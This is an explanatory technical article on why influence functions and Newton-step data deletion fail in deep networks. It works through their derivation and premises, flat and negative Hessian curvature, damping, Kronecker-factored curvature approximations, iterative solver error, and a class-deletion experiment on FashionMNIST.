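# Why influence functions fail in deep networks, and how their errors grow with large and repeated edits

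## What an influence function computes and what it assumes

An influence function estimates how a trained statistical model would change if its training data changed, without retraining it. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how much a few unusual observations can distort an estimate. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) traces it to Hampel's 1974 work and to Cook's methods from the same decade, which detect outliers in linear regression by measuring how the fitted line changes when one observation is removed. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning.

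Influence estimates can help trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Koh and Liang tested this on the hospital records of 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 young children, three of whom had returned to hospital within 30 days. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, and a logistic regression trained on the remaining data misjudged many children in the test set. The learned coefficients did little to explain the errors, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. But for one misjudged child, the four children left in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example. Influence scores also help find bad labels. After flipping a tenth of the labels in a set of emails, Koh and Liang repaired the data with fewer checks when they inspected the most influential emails first than when they began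 with those with the highest loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds another use, paying rights holders whose texts shaped a model. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by European and Californian privacy law, which lets people demand that their data be erased from trained models, and by the fact that retraining a large network for every request is impractical.

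Deleting data on request requires more accuracy from the formula than its other uses do, because the formula's output becomes the model's new parameters. Finding bad labels, for example, takes only a rough ranking of suspect examples. An edit is a change to the training data whose effect on the parameters is computed with a formula instead of a new training run. The simplest edit is deleting an example, and the examples that remain are the retained data.

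### Loss, gradient and Hessian

Training adjusts a model's parameters, a list of numbers θ that may run to billions. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on one training example z, and training looks for the θ that makes the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/n) [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Training finds parameters θ̂. The gradient ∇J is the list of slopes of the loss J, one for each parameter. It points uphill and is zero at a minimum. The Hessian, ∇²J, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. It has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and it scales a vector along each one by a number called the eigenvalue. If an eigenvalue is large and positive, the loss curves steeply upwards in that direction. If it is near zero, the loss barely curves, and if it is negative, the loss curves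 downwards, as it does in some directions at a saddle point. When all the eigenvalues are positive, the Hessian is called positive definite. The loss is then shaped like a bowl close up, and the Hessian has an inverse, whose eigenvalues are the reciprocals of the Hessian's.

### From a small change of weight to a formula

The direct way to learn what an example z contributed is leave-one-out retraining: train again without z and compare. Doing this for every example takes n training runs. The influence function replaces the removal with a gradual loss of weight. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set the argument out in full, and it begins with the objective

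J(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original average. At ε = 1/n the term for z cancels, and the loss on the retained data is left, up to a constant factor that does not move the minimum. (A penalty on large parameters does not change this. Koh and Liang fold it into each example's loss, so that a share of it goes out with the example, whereas Cui keeps it at full strength and divides the retained losses by n − 1. The two objectives differ only by a constant factor, so they define the same retrained model.)

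Let θ(ε) be the minimizer of the downweighted objective, so that θ(0) = θ̂. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This equation fixes θ(ε) only implicitly, and the implicit function theorem is what allows one to treat it as a curve. The theorem covers an equation that holds at one point and whose derivative with respect to the unknown has an inverse there. Near that point, the unknown is then a smooth function of the other quantity. In this case the derivative at ε = 0 is the Hessian H of the average loss at θ̂. If H has an inverse, the minimizer traces a smooth path away from θ̂ as z loses weight, at least for a short while. Differentiating the equation along the path gives

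[∇²J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] θ′(ε) − ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

and setting ε = 0, with g for the gradient of the loss on z at θ̂, leaves H θ′(0) = g, or

θ′(0) = H⁻¹ g

That is the influence function: the speed and direction in which the parameters set off when z begins to lose weight. To estimate a full deletion, one follows the tangent line all the way to ε = 1/n:

θ(1/n) ≈ θ̂ + (1/n) H⁻¹ g

Removing z moves the parameters towards higher loss on z, because training no longer works to reduce that loss. How far they move depends on the other examples, and Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the resistance of those examples to the removal. The inverse Hessian divides the part of g along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so a gradient component of 1 produces a movement of 0.01 where the curvature is 100 and of 100 where the curvature is 0.01 (both before the division by n). Cui points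 out that the largest shifts therefore come from examples whose gradients line up with the flattest directions, which are also where the method has problems in deep networks.

Usually the quantity of interest is a prediction and not the parameters themselves. By the chain rule, the change in the loss on a test example is its own gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ g

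A positive value means that the model would do worse on the test example without z, so z was helping. Koh and Liang's version has a minus sign because they compute the effect of adding weight to z. Sindlinger and colleagues, who work with language models, also rescale each score into a cosine between two transformed gradients. This keeps a few examples with huge gradients from dominating, but it discards the size of the predicted change, so the scores can still rank examples but can't be used to determine where the parameters should go.

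The same theory covers relabelling or rewriting an example. Koh and Liang move weight from the old version to the new one, and the estimated shift is −(1/n) H⁻¹ times the difference between the two gradients. The new version can differ from the old by any amount, because only the weight has to vary smoothly.

### The influence step and the Newton step

The same kind of step comes out of a more pictorial argument, and it is the one that Bui and colleagues use for deletion. Near θ̂, replace the loss on the retained data with its second-order Taylor expansion, the quadratic surrogate. Write gᵣ and Hᵣ for the gradient and Hessian of the retained-data loss at θ̂. For a movement d away from θ̂ the surrogate is

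loss at θ̂ + gᵣᵀd + ½ dᵀHᵣd

This is a bowl whose lowest point one can find by algebra: its gradient gᵣ + Hᵣd is zero at d = −Hᵣ⁻¹gᵣ. Jumping there is the Newton step. If θ̂ was a true minimum of the full loss, the gradients of all the examples cancelled, so the retained examples must now have a combined gradient equal and opposite to that of z. With H_z for the Hessian of the loss on z alone, the two steps are then

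influence step = (1/n) H⁻¹ g

Newton step = (1/n) (H − H_z/n)⁻¹ g

The influence step and the Newton step use the same gradient but different Hessians. The influence step uses the old Hessian, which still includes the deleted example, so it tilts the original bowl without changing its curvature. The Newton step also removes the example's curvature. Koh and Liang derive the Newton expression first, then get the influence function on the next line by dropping all terms beyond first order in ε.

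The average of ten numbers shows the difference between the influence step and the Newton step. Fitting a single parameter θ to the numbers 1 to 10 with the loss ½(x − θ)² gives their average, 5.5. Every example has a second derivative of 1, so H = 1. Deleting the number 10 leaves nine numbers that add up to 45, so the new average is 5 and the true shift is −0.5. The gradient of the deleted example's loss at 5.5 is 5.5 − 10 = −4.5, so the influence step is −4.5/10 = −0.45, or 0.9 of the true shift. The Newton step uses the curvature from the remaining nine examples, 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and gives −0.45/0.9 = −0.5, which is exact.

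The Newton step is exact here because the loss is a perfect quadratic and the surrogate coincides with it. The influence step is not exact, because it follows a tangent to the path θ(ε), which bends even when the loss is quadratic. In this example the minimizer moves by −4.5 ε/(1 − ε), which has slope −4.5 at ε = 0 and steepens as ε grows. The influence step therefore falls short by a tenth. This is a linearization error, which comes from treating a curved response as a straight line.

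The shortfall is the same whichever of the ten numbers is removed, so it doesn't change their ranking. In regression, the shortfall varies with each example's leverage h, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the curvature in the example's own direction comes from that example. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) point out in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that for linear and logistic regression, dividing the influence step for one example by 1 − h gives the Newton step. In the average of ten numbers, h is 1/10, so the influence step is 0.9 times the Newton step.

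Influence functions can rank points wrongly even in a least-squares fit. Take a line through the origin fitted to five points, four at x = 1 and one at x = 4. The far point has a leverage of 16/20, so the influence step recovers only a fifth of the effect of deleting it, compared with 19/20 for each of the others. If the residuals are −5, 1, 0 and 0 at the near points and 1 at the far point, the influence step estimates that the slope changes by 0.25 when the worst-fitting near point is deleted and by 0.20 when the far point is deleted. The true changes are 0.26 and 1.00. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives a similar example, in which the influence function ranks one point first although removing another, which has the highest leverage, changes the test prediction most. Such errors can occur even when estimated and true effects correlate highly over the whole dataset, because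 they are concentrated at the extreme points, which are often the ones that matter.

In ordinary least squares the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so their average is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. The typical shortfall is therefore about 1% with 100 examples per parameter and about 50% with two.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, split the error of the influence estimate into the gap between the true effect and the Newton estimate, and the gap between the Newton and influence estimates. The first gap depends only on third and higher derivatives of the loss, so it vanishes for a quadratic. It was small in most of their logistic regressions, where most of the error came from the second gap, which arises because the influence estimate ignores how removing data changes the Hessian.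 They also show that when one point is removed from a linear classifier's training data, the influence estimate is never larger in size than the Newton estimate. This need not hold in a neural network, where a single example can contribute negative curvature. Removing such an example increases the curvature of the remaining loss, which makes the influence step too long.

The Newton step is much better, but people still use influence functions, mainly because they take less computation. One inverse Hessian serves for every influence estimate, and to first order the effects of separate deletions add up, whereas the Newton step needs a new inverse for each set of examples to be deleted.

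### Five premises

Either step can approximate retraining if five conditions hold: the parameters are at a minimum of the training loss, the Hessian there is positive definite, retraining would return to the nearby minimum, the edit is small enough that the curvature hardly changes, and the inverse Hessian is accurate.

The derivation starts by assuming that θ̂ minimizes J, so the gradient of J there is zero. If training stopped early, the gradient is not zero. Koh and Liang show that a Newton step from such a point contains an extra term that is unrelated to z and only continues the unfinished training. The influence formula omits this term, but retraining by taking further steps includes it, so the two disagree even if the formula captures the contribution of z exactly.

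A positive definite Hessian has an inverse, without which neither step exists, and ensures that the point where the surrogate's gradient vanishes is a minimum. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the formula still gives an answer, but the step leads to the surrogate's maximum along that eigenvector. For the Newton step, the Hessian of the retained data must be positive definite. This can fail even when the full Hessian is positive definite, if the deleted example was the only one that supplied curvature in some direction. The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue.

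The implicit function theorem describes one path that starts at θ̂, but it does not guarantee that an actual training run would end on that path. A warm start, which retrains from the already trained parameters, at least begins where the path does. A cold start, which retrains from the original initialization, may reach a different minimum. Bae and colleagues note that the distinction disappears when the loss is strongly convex, because there is then only one minimum for both to reach.

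The edit needs to be small because deleting an example can change the curvature of the loss in two ways. It removes that example's contribution, and it moves the parameters to a point where the loss on the retained examples may have different curvature. The Newton step accounts for the lost contribution, but neither it nor the influence-function step accounts for the move. Both treat the loss as having the same second derivatives at the new parameters as at θ̂. This is often harmless when deleting one example among many thousands in a well-conditioned model, but less so when deleting a large group.

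The last premise concerns computation. A network with a million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the time needed to invert it directly grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix. They solve for H⁻¹v using only products of one example's Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. One of their methods starts from v and repeatedly replaces the current guess u with v + (I − H)u, where I is the identity matrix and a randomly drawn example stands in for the whole dataset in H. If the loss is scaled so that no eigenvalue exceeds 1, the guess approaches H⁻¹v, but slowly where the curvature is low. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.001, more than a third of the error remains after a thousand rounds. Stopping early therefore shortens the step in flat directions, much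 as damping does. For language models even this takes a lot of computation, and the three methods that Sindlinger and colleagues compare all replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to compute with. The crudest, GradSim, uses the identity matrix and so ignores curvature.

Bae and colleagues divide the distance between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five measurable parts that correspond closely to the premises. The non-convergence gap comes from parameters that are not at a minimum, the warm-start gap from retraining that ends at a different solution, the linearization error from the size of the edit, and the solver error from the approximate inverse. The proximity gap matches a premise less directly, because it measures the effect of damping, which is used to repair a Hessian that is not positive definite.

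### Convex everywhere, or only near the minimum

Positive definiteness of the Hessian at θ̂ is a different condition from convexity of the loss, although discussions of influence functions often summarise their premises as a requirement that the loss be convex. A loss is strictly convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph in between, and such a loss has at most one minimum. It is strongly convex when all the Hessian's eigenvalues exceed the same positive number at every setting of the parameters. Both conditions cover the whole parameter space, whereas positive definiteness at θ̂ concerns a single point and, for a smooth loss, extends only to some neighbourhood of it. Strict convexity also does not guarantee positive definiteness at the minimum. For example, the function θ⁴ is strictly convex, but its second derivative is zero at its minimum, so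 the influence function does not exist there.

Even simple models may not be strongly convex everywhere. In logistic regression, each example contributes curvature in proportion to ŷ(1 − ŷ), where ŷ is the predicted probability. As the parameters grow in a fixed direction, the predictions approach 0 or 1 and the curvature shrinks exponentially, so it has no positive lower bound. A penalty of strength λ on large parameters restores a lower bound, but *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that this helps little, because the older error bounds for the Newton step grow as 1/λ³, which is a billion at λ = 0.001, and practitioners choose small penalties.

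Their own theorem requires much weaker assumptions. Within a ball of radius r around the point where the Newton step lands, the curvature of the retained-data loss must stay above some positive number c. Along the step, the change in the Hessian, multiplied by the step, must never exceed some size b. If b/c is smaller than r, the retained-data loss has a local minimum within b/c of the landing point. The proof starts from the fact that the Newton step would bring the retained-data gradient to exactly zero if the curvature stayed constant. Any gradient that remains at the landing point, called the gradient residual, therefore comes from the change in curvature and is at most b. In any direction from the landing point, the slope rises at a rate of at least c, so the loss must be increasing beyond a distance of b/c. The lowest point in the ball therefore lies within that distance.

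Some earlier analyses also relaxed the global assumption, requiring strong convexity only around the retrained parameters or along the line leading to them. But finding those parameters requires retraining, whereas one can compute the centre of Rubinstein and Hopkins's ball without it.

Convexity near the landing point guarantees that a minimum exists close by. If the loss is also convex everywhere, that minimum is the global one, and the bound applies to the retrained model. A deep network's loss is not convex everywhere, so the theorem, even when its local conditions hold, shows only that there is a nearby minimum that retraining might have reached.

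## Flat and negatively curved directions in trained networks

Even the guarantee with the weakest assumptions for the Newton step requires the loss on the retained data to curve upwards in every direction around the point where the step ends. Trained neural networks rarely meet this condition. Their loss is almost flat in most directions and curves downwards in some, so the inverse Hessian either does not exist or has very large entries. Practical methods replace it with another matrix, and that choice can change the length of the step by a factor of ten thousand.

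### The measured spectrum

The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its eigenvalues. Researchers can compute the Hessian's spectrum exactly for a small network. For a large one, they use the Lanczos algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies the Hessian by vectors and uses the products to estimate how densely the eigenvalues lie around each value. They don't have to compute the Hessian itself, because its product with a short vector is roughly the difference between the gradients at two points separated by that vector.

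Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, reviews measurements that go back to 1998. Most of the measured eigenvalues are near zero, and a few outliers are much larger. In a classifier, the number of outliers is close to the number of classes. The same pattern appears across architectures and datasets, and even in very small networks.

In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a convolutional network with 20,728 parameters that sorts FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, into ten classes. The rank of the network's Hessian, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, fell quickly as training converged. Longer training brings the parameters closer to a minimum, as the influence formula requires, but it also makes the Hessian harder to invert.

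Negative eigenvalues can shrink toward zero during training. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) follows networks that learn to solve differential equations. Nearly all their eigenvalues were zero throughout training, while the most negative one started at a magnitude between 10 and 100 and shrank to about zero. In language models, some negative curvature seems to remain. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, a model with about seven billion parameters, by training two million added parameters on invented questions and answers. They found some negative eigenvalues alongside a large concentration at zero.

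Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They measured the loss on short Wikipedia passages and do not know what the model was trained on. The parameters may therefore be far from any minimum of that loss, so the result is weak evidence about the curvature of the training loss.

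### Why the curvature vanishes or turns negative

A model with only two parameters can have both flat and negatively curved directions. Let its prediction be w₁w₂, its target 1 and its loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum. At the point (1, 1), the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 2 along (1, 1), where the product changes, and an eigenvalue of 0 along (1, −1), where one parameter grows as the other shrinks. More data would not remove the zero eigenvalue, because the prediction depends only on the product. At (0, 0) the gradient is also zero, but the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The loss falls when both parameters grow together, so the origin is a saddle point. Training can slow down near such a point, and stop there, because the gradient is small.

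Large networks have many more ways to offset a change in one parameter with changes in others. If the layers are linear, one can multiply a layer's output by any invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer. For a layer of N units, this gives N² directions in which the network's outputs do not change. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) argue in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* that the bulk, the large group of eigenvalues near zero, comes mostly from approximate forms of these symmetries. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, preserves only the rescaling of individual units. It breaks the other symmetries weakly, so their eigenvalues are small instead of exactly zero.

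Kühn and Rosenow compared an image classifier with 410,880 parameters to a linear version of the same network. With 100 strongly varying input dimensions and 9 independent outputs, the linear version would have only 900 steep directions. The 5,000 leading eigenvectors of the real network's Hessian covered 95% of the space spanned by those 900 directions. Nearly all the remaining 400,000 or so eigenvectors must therefore lie where the linear network is flat.

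An older explanation for the flat directions is that the network has more parameters than training examples. If a network has a single output, each example can add curvature in only one direction of parameter space (apart from a term that vanishes when the network fits its data), so some directions must remain flat. Arjevani objects that the bulk of near-zero eigenvalues persists even when the examples far outnumber the parameters. Collecting more data therefore does not make the Hessian safe to invert.

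### How the step goes wrong

Suppose the retained-data Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, and the gradient is 0.01 along each eigenvector. The Newton step divides each component of the gradient by its eigenvalue, so it moves the parameters by 0.01 in the steep direction and by 100 in the flat one.

The surrogate predicts that the long movement will lower the loss by 0.5, assuming the curvature stays at 0.0001 over all 100 units. If the curvature grew by 0.0001 with each unit, the minimum in the flat direction would be only 13 units away, and the Newton step would be more than seven times too long. The same rate of change would make no noticeable difference in the steep direction.

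An eigenvalue of −0.0001 would give a step of the same length in the opposite direction, uphill.

Flat directions can safely be ignored when the symmetry behind them is exact, because no example's gradient then has any component along them. When the symmetry is only approximate, suppose that moving one unit along such a direction changes the outputs by about δ on both training and test examples. The gradient in that direction is then proportional to δ and the curvature to δ², so the step, which is the gradient divided by the curvature, grows as 1/δ. The predicted change in test loss is the step multiplied by the test gradient, which is also proportional to δ, so δ cancels. A nearly flat direction can therefore contribute as much to an influence score as a steep one, but an actual edit would have to move the parameters much further to produce that contribution.

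### Pseudo-inverse and damping

If some eigenvalues are exactly zero, many parameter settings can minimise the surrogate equally well. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that the edit then has no unique response for an influence function to approximate. The pseudo-inverse gives the solution that changes the parameters least. It inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the parameters unchanged in the remaining directions.

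The pseudo-inverse does not help with eigenvalues close to zero, and a trained network has many of them. Treating eigenvalues with magnitude below some cut-off as zero makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice. With a cut-off of 0.0001, the pseudo-inverse multiplies the gradient by about 9,100 in a direction with eigenvalue 0.00011 and by zero in a direction with eigenvalue 0.00009. It also keeps the wrong sign of any negative eigenvalue whose magnitude is above the cut-off.

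Damping is smoother. Adding 0.01 to both eigenvalues in the example reduces the steep step only slightly, from 0.01 to 0.0099, but cuts the flat step from 100 to about 0.99. In general, damping of strength γ multiplies the step along an eigenvector with positive eigenvalue λ by λ/(λ + γ). This biases the estimate against flat directions. Bae and colleagues show that damping also changes what the influence function estimates, because it penalises any movement away from the current parameters.

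Negative eigenvalues make the strength of the damping critical. With damping of 0.01, an eigenvalue of −0.0001 becomes 0.0099, and the step turns downhill with a length of about 1. But an eigenvalue of −0.0099 becomes 0.0001, which lengthens the step from about 1 to about 100. An eigenvalue of −0.02 remains negative, and the step still goes uphill. The damping therefore has to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue by a clear margin, which may make it much larger than most of the positive ones. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) sets the damping in proportion to the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. This adapts the damping to the scale of the loss, but someone still has to choose the proportion.

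Training with a penalty on large parameters also raises the eigenvalues. In *Deeper Understanding of Black-box Predictions via Generalized Influence Functions*, Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023) examined the 500 eigenvalues of largest magnitude for a network that classifies handwritten digits. A strong enough penalty eliminated the negative ones when the network was trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, but with squared error the necessary penalty could be too strong to use. They add that the necessary strength can't be known in advance, and the method doesn't help with a network already trained without a penalty.

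Some methods avoid inverting the Hessian. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates influence from how losses vary together across parameter settings sampled near the trained ones. The leading term of this estimate is the damped influence function. The strength with which the sampler holds the parameters in place acts as the damping γ, so it still has to be chosen.

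### The Gauss-Newton matrix and its approximations

The Hessian of a network's loss is the sum of the Gauss-Newton matrix and a residual. The Gauss-Newton matrix is what the Hessian would be if the outputs were linear in the parameters, so it includes only the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The residual contains the curvature of each output with respect to the parameters, weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. For squared error and cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible.

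Dropping the residual introduces little error when the network fits its training data well, because the weights in the residual are then close to zero. In the two-parameter model, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Hessian at the minimum (1, 1). At the saddle point (0, 0), the Gauss-Newton matrix is zero, so it captures neither the upward nor the downward curvature there.

Even this matrix is too large to store for most networks. A common shortcut keeps only the blocks that belong to single layers and sets the curvature between layers to zero. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) also approximates each block. A layer's gradient on one example is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradients that flow back to its outputs. K-FAC assumes that these two are statistically independent, so it can replace the block with the Kronecker product of two small matrices that can be inverted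 separately. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries and the two factors have a million each. A refinement, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but re-estimates the curvature along each of them.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested whether these shortcuts affect the quality of influence estimates. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, then retrained them about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data. They scored each approximation by how well it ranked the halves by their effect on predictions. The full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. More accurate curvature gave better estimates, especially in deeper networks.

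Hong and colleagues also measured how much each shortcut contributed to the error in the inverse and to the drop in score between the full Hessian and K-FAC. A shortcut's share of the error often differed greatly from its share of the drop. In eight-layer networks after 10 passes through the data, switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix caused under 4% of the error but 72% of the drop in score. After 1,000 passes, it caused only 5% of the drop. The largest share, 47%, then came from ignoring the curvature between layers, which caused just 8% of the error. The abstract attributes most of the error and most of the lost accuracy to K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues, but they caused less than half of the drop in score in every setting the paper tabulates.

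The curvature between layers is also substantial in language models. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of Qwen-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, by random vectors and compared the results with those from using only each layer's own block. The relative error averaged 0.94. In a larger model fine-tuned to write code, it was 1.21, which is worse than using zero as the estimate. The test shows that the blocks leave out most of the matrix, but it uses the full Hessian, random vectors and no inversion, so it does not directly measure the error of a damped Gauss-Newton step.

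Crude curvature estimates can still help find relevant data. In the experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues with GPT-2-style models, K-FAC was the most consistent of three methods, and ignoring curvature gave the worst results. Correcting the eigenvalues brought no clear gain, unlike in the digit experiments. However, the GPT-2 experiments checked whether the ten top-ranked sentences contained the relevant grammatical pattern or fact, which is a looser test than predicting the outcome of retraining. For reflexive pronouns, one of the four grammatical patterns, simple word matching found relevant examples every time, whereas the influence methods reached at most 30%.

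### Solver error

Iterative solvers avoid these structural shortcuts, but stopping them early introduces another error. The conjugate gradient method minimises the surrogate along a sequence of directions, each chosen to preserve the progress made along earlier ones. In exact arithmetic, it needs as many rounds as there are distinct eigenvalues. In the example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, it gives a movement of about 0.02 in both directions after one round and the exact answer, 0.01 and 100, after two. A network has too many distinct eigenvalues for the method to finish, so practitioners stop it early. The method also assumes upward curvature and works poorly with Hessians estimated from small batches of data.

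LiSSA, the repeated-update method that Koh and Liang used, tolerates small batches. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that after J rounds with step size α, it has multiplied the gradient along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by

[1 − (1 − αλ)ᴶ] / λ ≈ 1 / (λ + 1/(αJ))

Stopping after J rounds therefore acts like damping of strength 1/(αJ). With α = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the movement after 1,000 rounds is 9.5, while the exact answer is 100. Getting within 1% of that answer takes about 46,000 rounds.

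If λ is negative, the factor 1 − αλ exceeds 1, so the updates grow without limit and more rounds make the estimate worse. An eigenvalue of −0.01 multiplies the latest term by about 21,000 over a thousand rounds. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) therefore adds damping before running the same series, which prevents this growth only if the damping is large enough.

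Wang and colleagues speed up LiSSA by rescaling each update with EK-FAC, so that flat and steep directions converge at more similar rates. Their method, ASTRA, usually converged within 200 rounds, while plain LiSSA can take thousands. Like Hong and colleagues, they checked the estimates against models retrained on random halves of the data. For an image classifier with convolutional layers, where EK-FAC makes extra assumptions, the rank correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.6 when they averaged the estimates over several trained models.

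They then restricted the estimates to directions with curvature above various thresholds, and accuracy fell when they left out the flatter directions. This agrees with the cancellation of δ above. Heavy damping therefore makes attribution less accurate, even though an edit may need it to keep the step short.

Bae and colleagues found that solver and linearization error were at least ten times smaller than the other gaps in most of their networks. But they compared the estimates with the solution of a damped problem, so their solver error does not include the bias from damping.

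### Letting the step length set the damping

Fixed damping takes no account of how far the step will go. Cubic regularization, a technique from optimization that Bui and colleagues apply to deletion, increases the damping as the step gets longer. It starts from a number L that limits how much the Hessian can change per unit of distance. At a distance ‖d‖ from the current parameters, the true loss can then exceed the quadratic surrogate by at most (L/6)‖d‖³. Adding this amount gives a new surrogate that never lies below the true loss:

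loss at θ̂ + gᵣᵀd + ½ dᵀHᵣd + (L/6)‖d‖³

The gradient of ‖d‖³ is 3‖d‖d, so at the minimum

gᵣ + Hᵣd + (L/2)‖d‖d = 0

and therefore

d = −(Hᵣ + γI)⁻¹gᵣ, with γ = (L/2)‖d‖

This is a damped Newton step whose damping is proportional to its own length. Since the length also depends on the damping, the right damping has to be found by search. In their 2024 version of the method, Bui and colleagues start with just enough damping to make every eigenvalue positive, compute the step, and adjust the damping until it is in the required proportion to the step's length. More damping always shortens the step, so only one value meets this condition.

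In the example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, setting L = 5 gives a damping of about 0.16. The parameters then move 0.009 in the steep direction and 0.063 in the flat one. If both gradients were a hundred times smaller, the damping would fall to about a tenth, because a shorter step needs less damping.

The method requires a value for L, which nobody knows for a real network. Bui and colleagues use values from 5 to 400 for different tasks, although they report that the results are not very sensitive to the choice. When the lowest eigenvalue λ is negative, the damping must be at least |λ|, so the step must be at least 2|λ|/L long. At a saddle point, the method would therefore move the parameters even if no data had been deleted. This movement lowers the loss on the retained data, but it continues the original training and is unrelated to the deletion.

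The exact version needs the full Hessian, so Bui and colleagues also developed a stochastic version that uses only Hessian-vector products computed on small batches. Because this version takes only five inner updates per batch, early stopping also limits the step, so we cannot attribute its results to the cubic term alone.

### Deleting a class from a small network

Bui and colleagues compared these remedies on the FashionMNIST network by deleting all the examples of one class. As a reference, they retrained the network without that class. The table gives their averages over three runs, with accuracies in percent.

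| | Accuracy on deleted class | Accuracy on retained data | Accuracy on test data | Step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 86.0 | 89.9 | 88.4 | – |
| Retraining | 0.0 | 91.2 | 81.3 | – |
| Newton with pseudo-inverse | 1.4 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 3,709 |
| Newton with damping of 0.001 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 839 |
| Cubic regularization | 1.4 | 88.7 | 79.2 | 0.36 |
| Stochastic cubic regularization | 0.1 | 90.9 | 81.0 | 0.38 |

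The pseudo-inverse and the small damping removed the class only by destroying the network, whose accuracy on the retained data fell to about chance for ten classes. The standard deviations of the step lengths, 3,365 and 743, were almost as large as the averages, as expected if a few eigenvalues close to zero determine the step.

Both cubic methods came close to retraining. Ordinary gradient descent on the retained data left accuracy on the deleted class at 85%, so a little further training does not explain the result. But DELETE, a heuristic method that does not use the Hessian, reached 0%, 91.0% and 81.0% on the three measures, so the Hessian is not essential for good accuracy.

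Bui and colleagues also deleted a random 80% of the training examples. The pseudo-inverse and the small damping again brought accuracy down to 8–10% on every measure. Cubic regularization gave 86.1% accuracy on the deleted examples, and retraining gave 85.4%. This comparison is less demanding because the original network already scored 88.9%.

The cubic term's advantage is often smaller than the table suggests, because a cubic step is a damped Newton step. With L = 5 and a step length of 0.36, its damping is 2.5 × 0.36 = 0.9, which is 900 times the 0.001 used in the failed Newton run. Ordinary damping of 0.9 would have produced the same step. The results therefore show that 0.001 was far too little and that the cubic rule found a workable value without a search over validation results. They do not show that the cubic rule outperforms well-tuned damping.

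Damping of 0.9 also leaves little of the Hessian's information in the step. Along directions where the eigenvalue is close to zero, the parameters move by about 1.1 times the gradient, as in one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1.1. Only the few eigenvalues comparable to 0.9 or larger change the step noticeably. Llama-2's Hessian is too large for the exact methods, so Bui and colleagues tested only the stochastic version on that model, with repeated deletions.

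## Whether retraining returns to the nearby minimum

Two of the five premises concern the training runs. The original run must have ended at a minimum, and a new run without the deleted example must end at the minimum right beside it. Deep networks usually meet neither condition. Researchers disagree about whether this makes influence functions wrong or only means that they estimate something other than retraining.

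Cold and warm starts can end at different minima even in a model with two parameters, a and b. Suppose that the model predicts a for one training example and b for another, that both targets are 1, and that the loss is half the squared error. Training from a = b = 0 ends at a = b = 1. If the second example is then deleted, nothing in the retained data affects b, so a cold start from a = b = 0 ends at a = 1, b = 0. A warm start stays at a = b = 1, where the retained loss is zero. The influence step is also zero, because the model fits the deleted example exactly and the gradient of its loss is therefore zero. The influence function thus predicts none of the change in b that retraining from a cold start produces.

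Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. Bae and colleagues point out that on a quadratic loss with many minima, gradient descent ends at the minimum closest to its starting point.

### Measures of agreement

To test an influence function, researchers delete training examples, retrain, and compare the measured changes in test loss with the estimates. The outcome depends on how they score the comparison.

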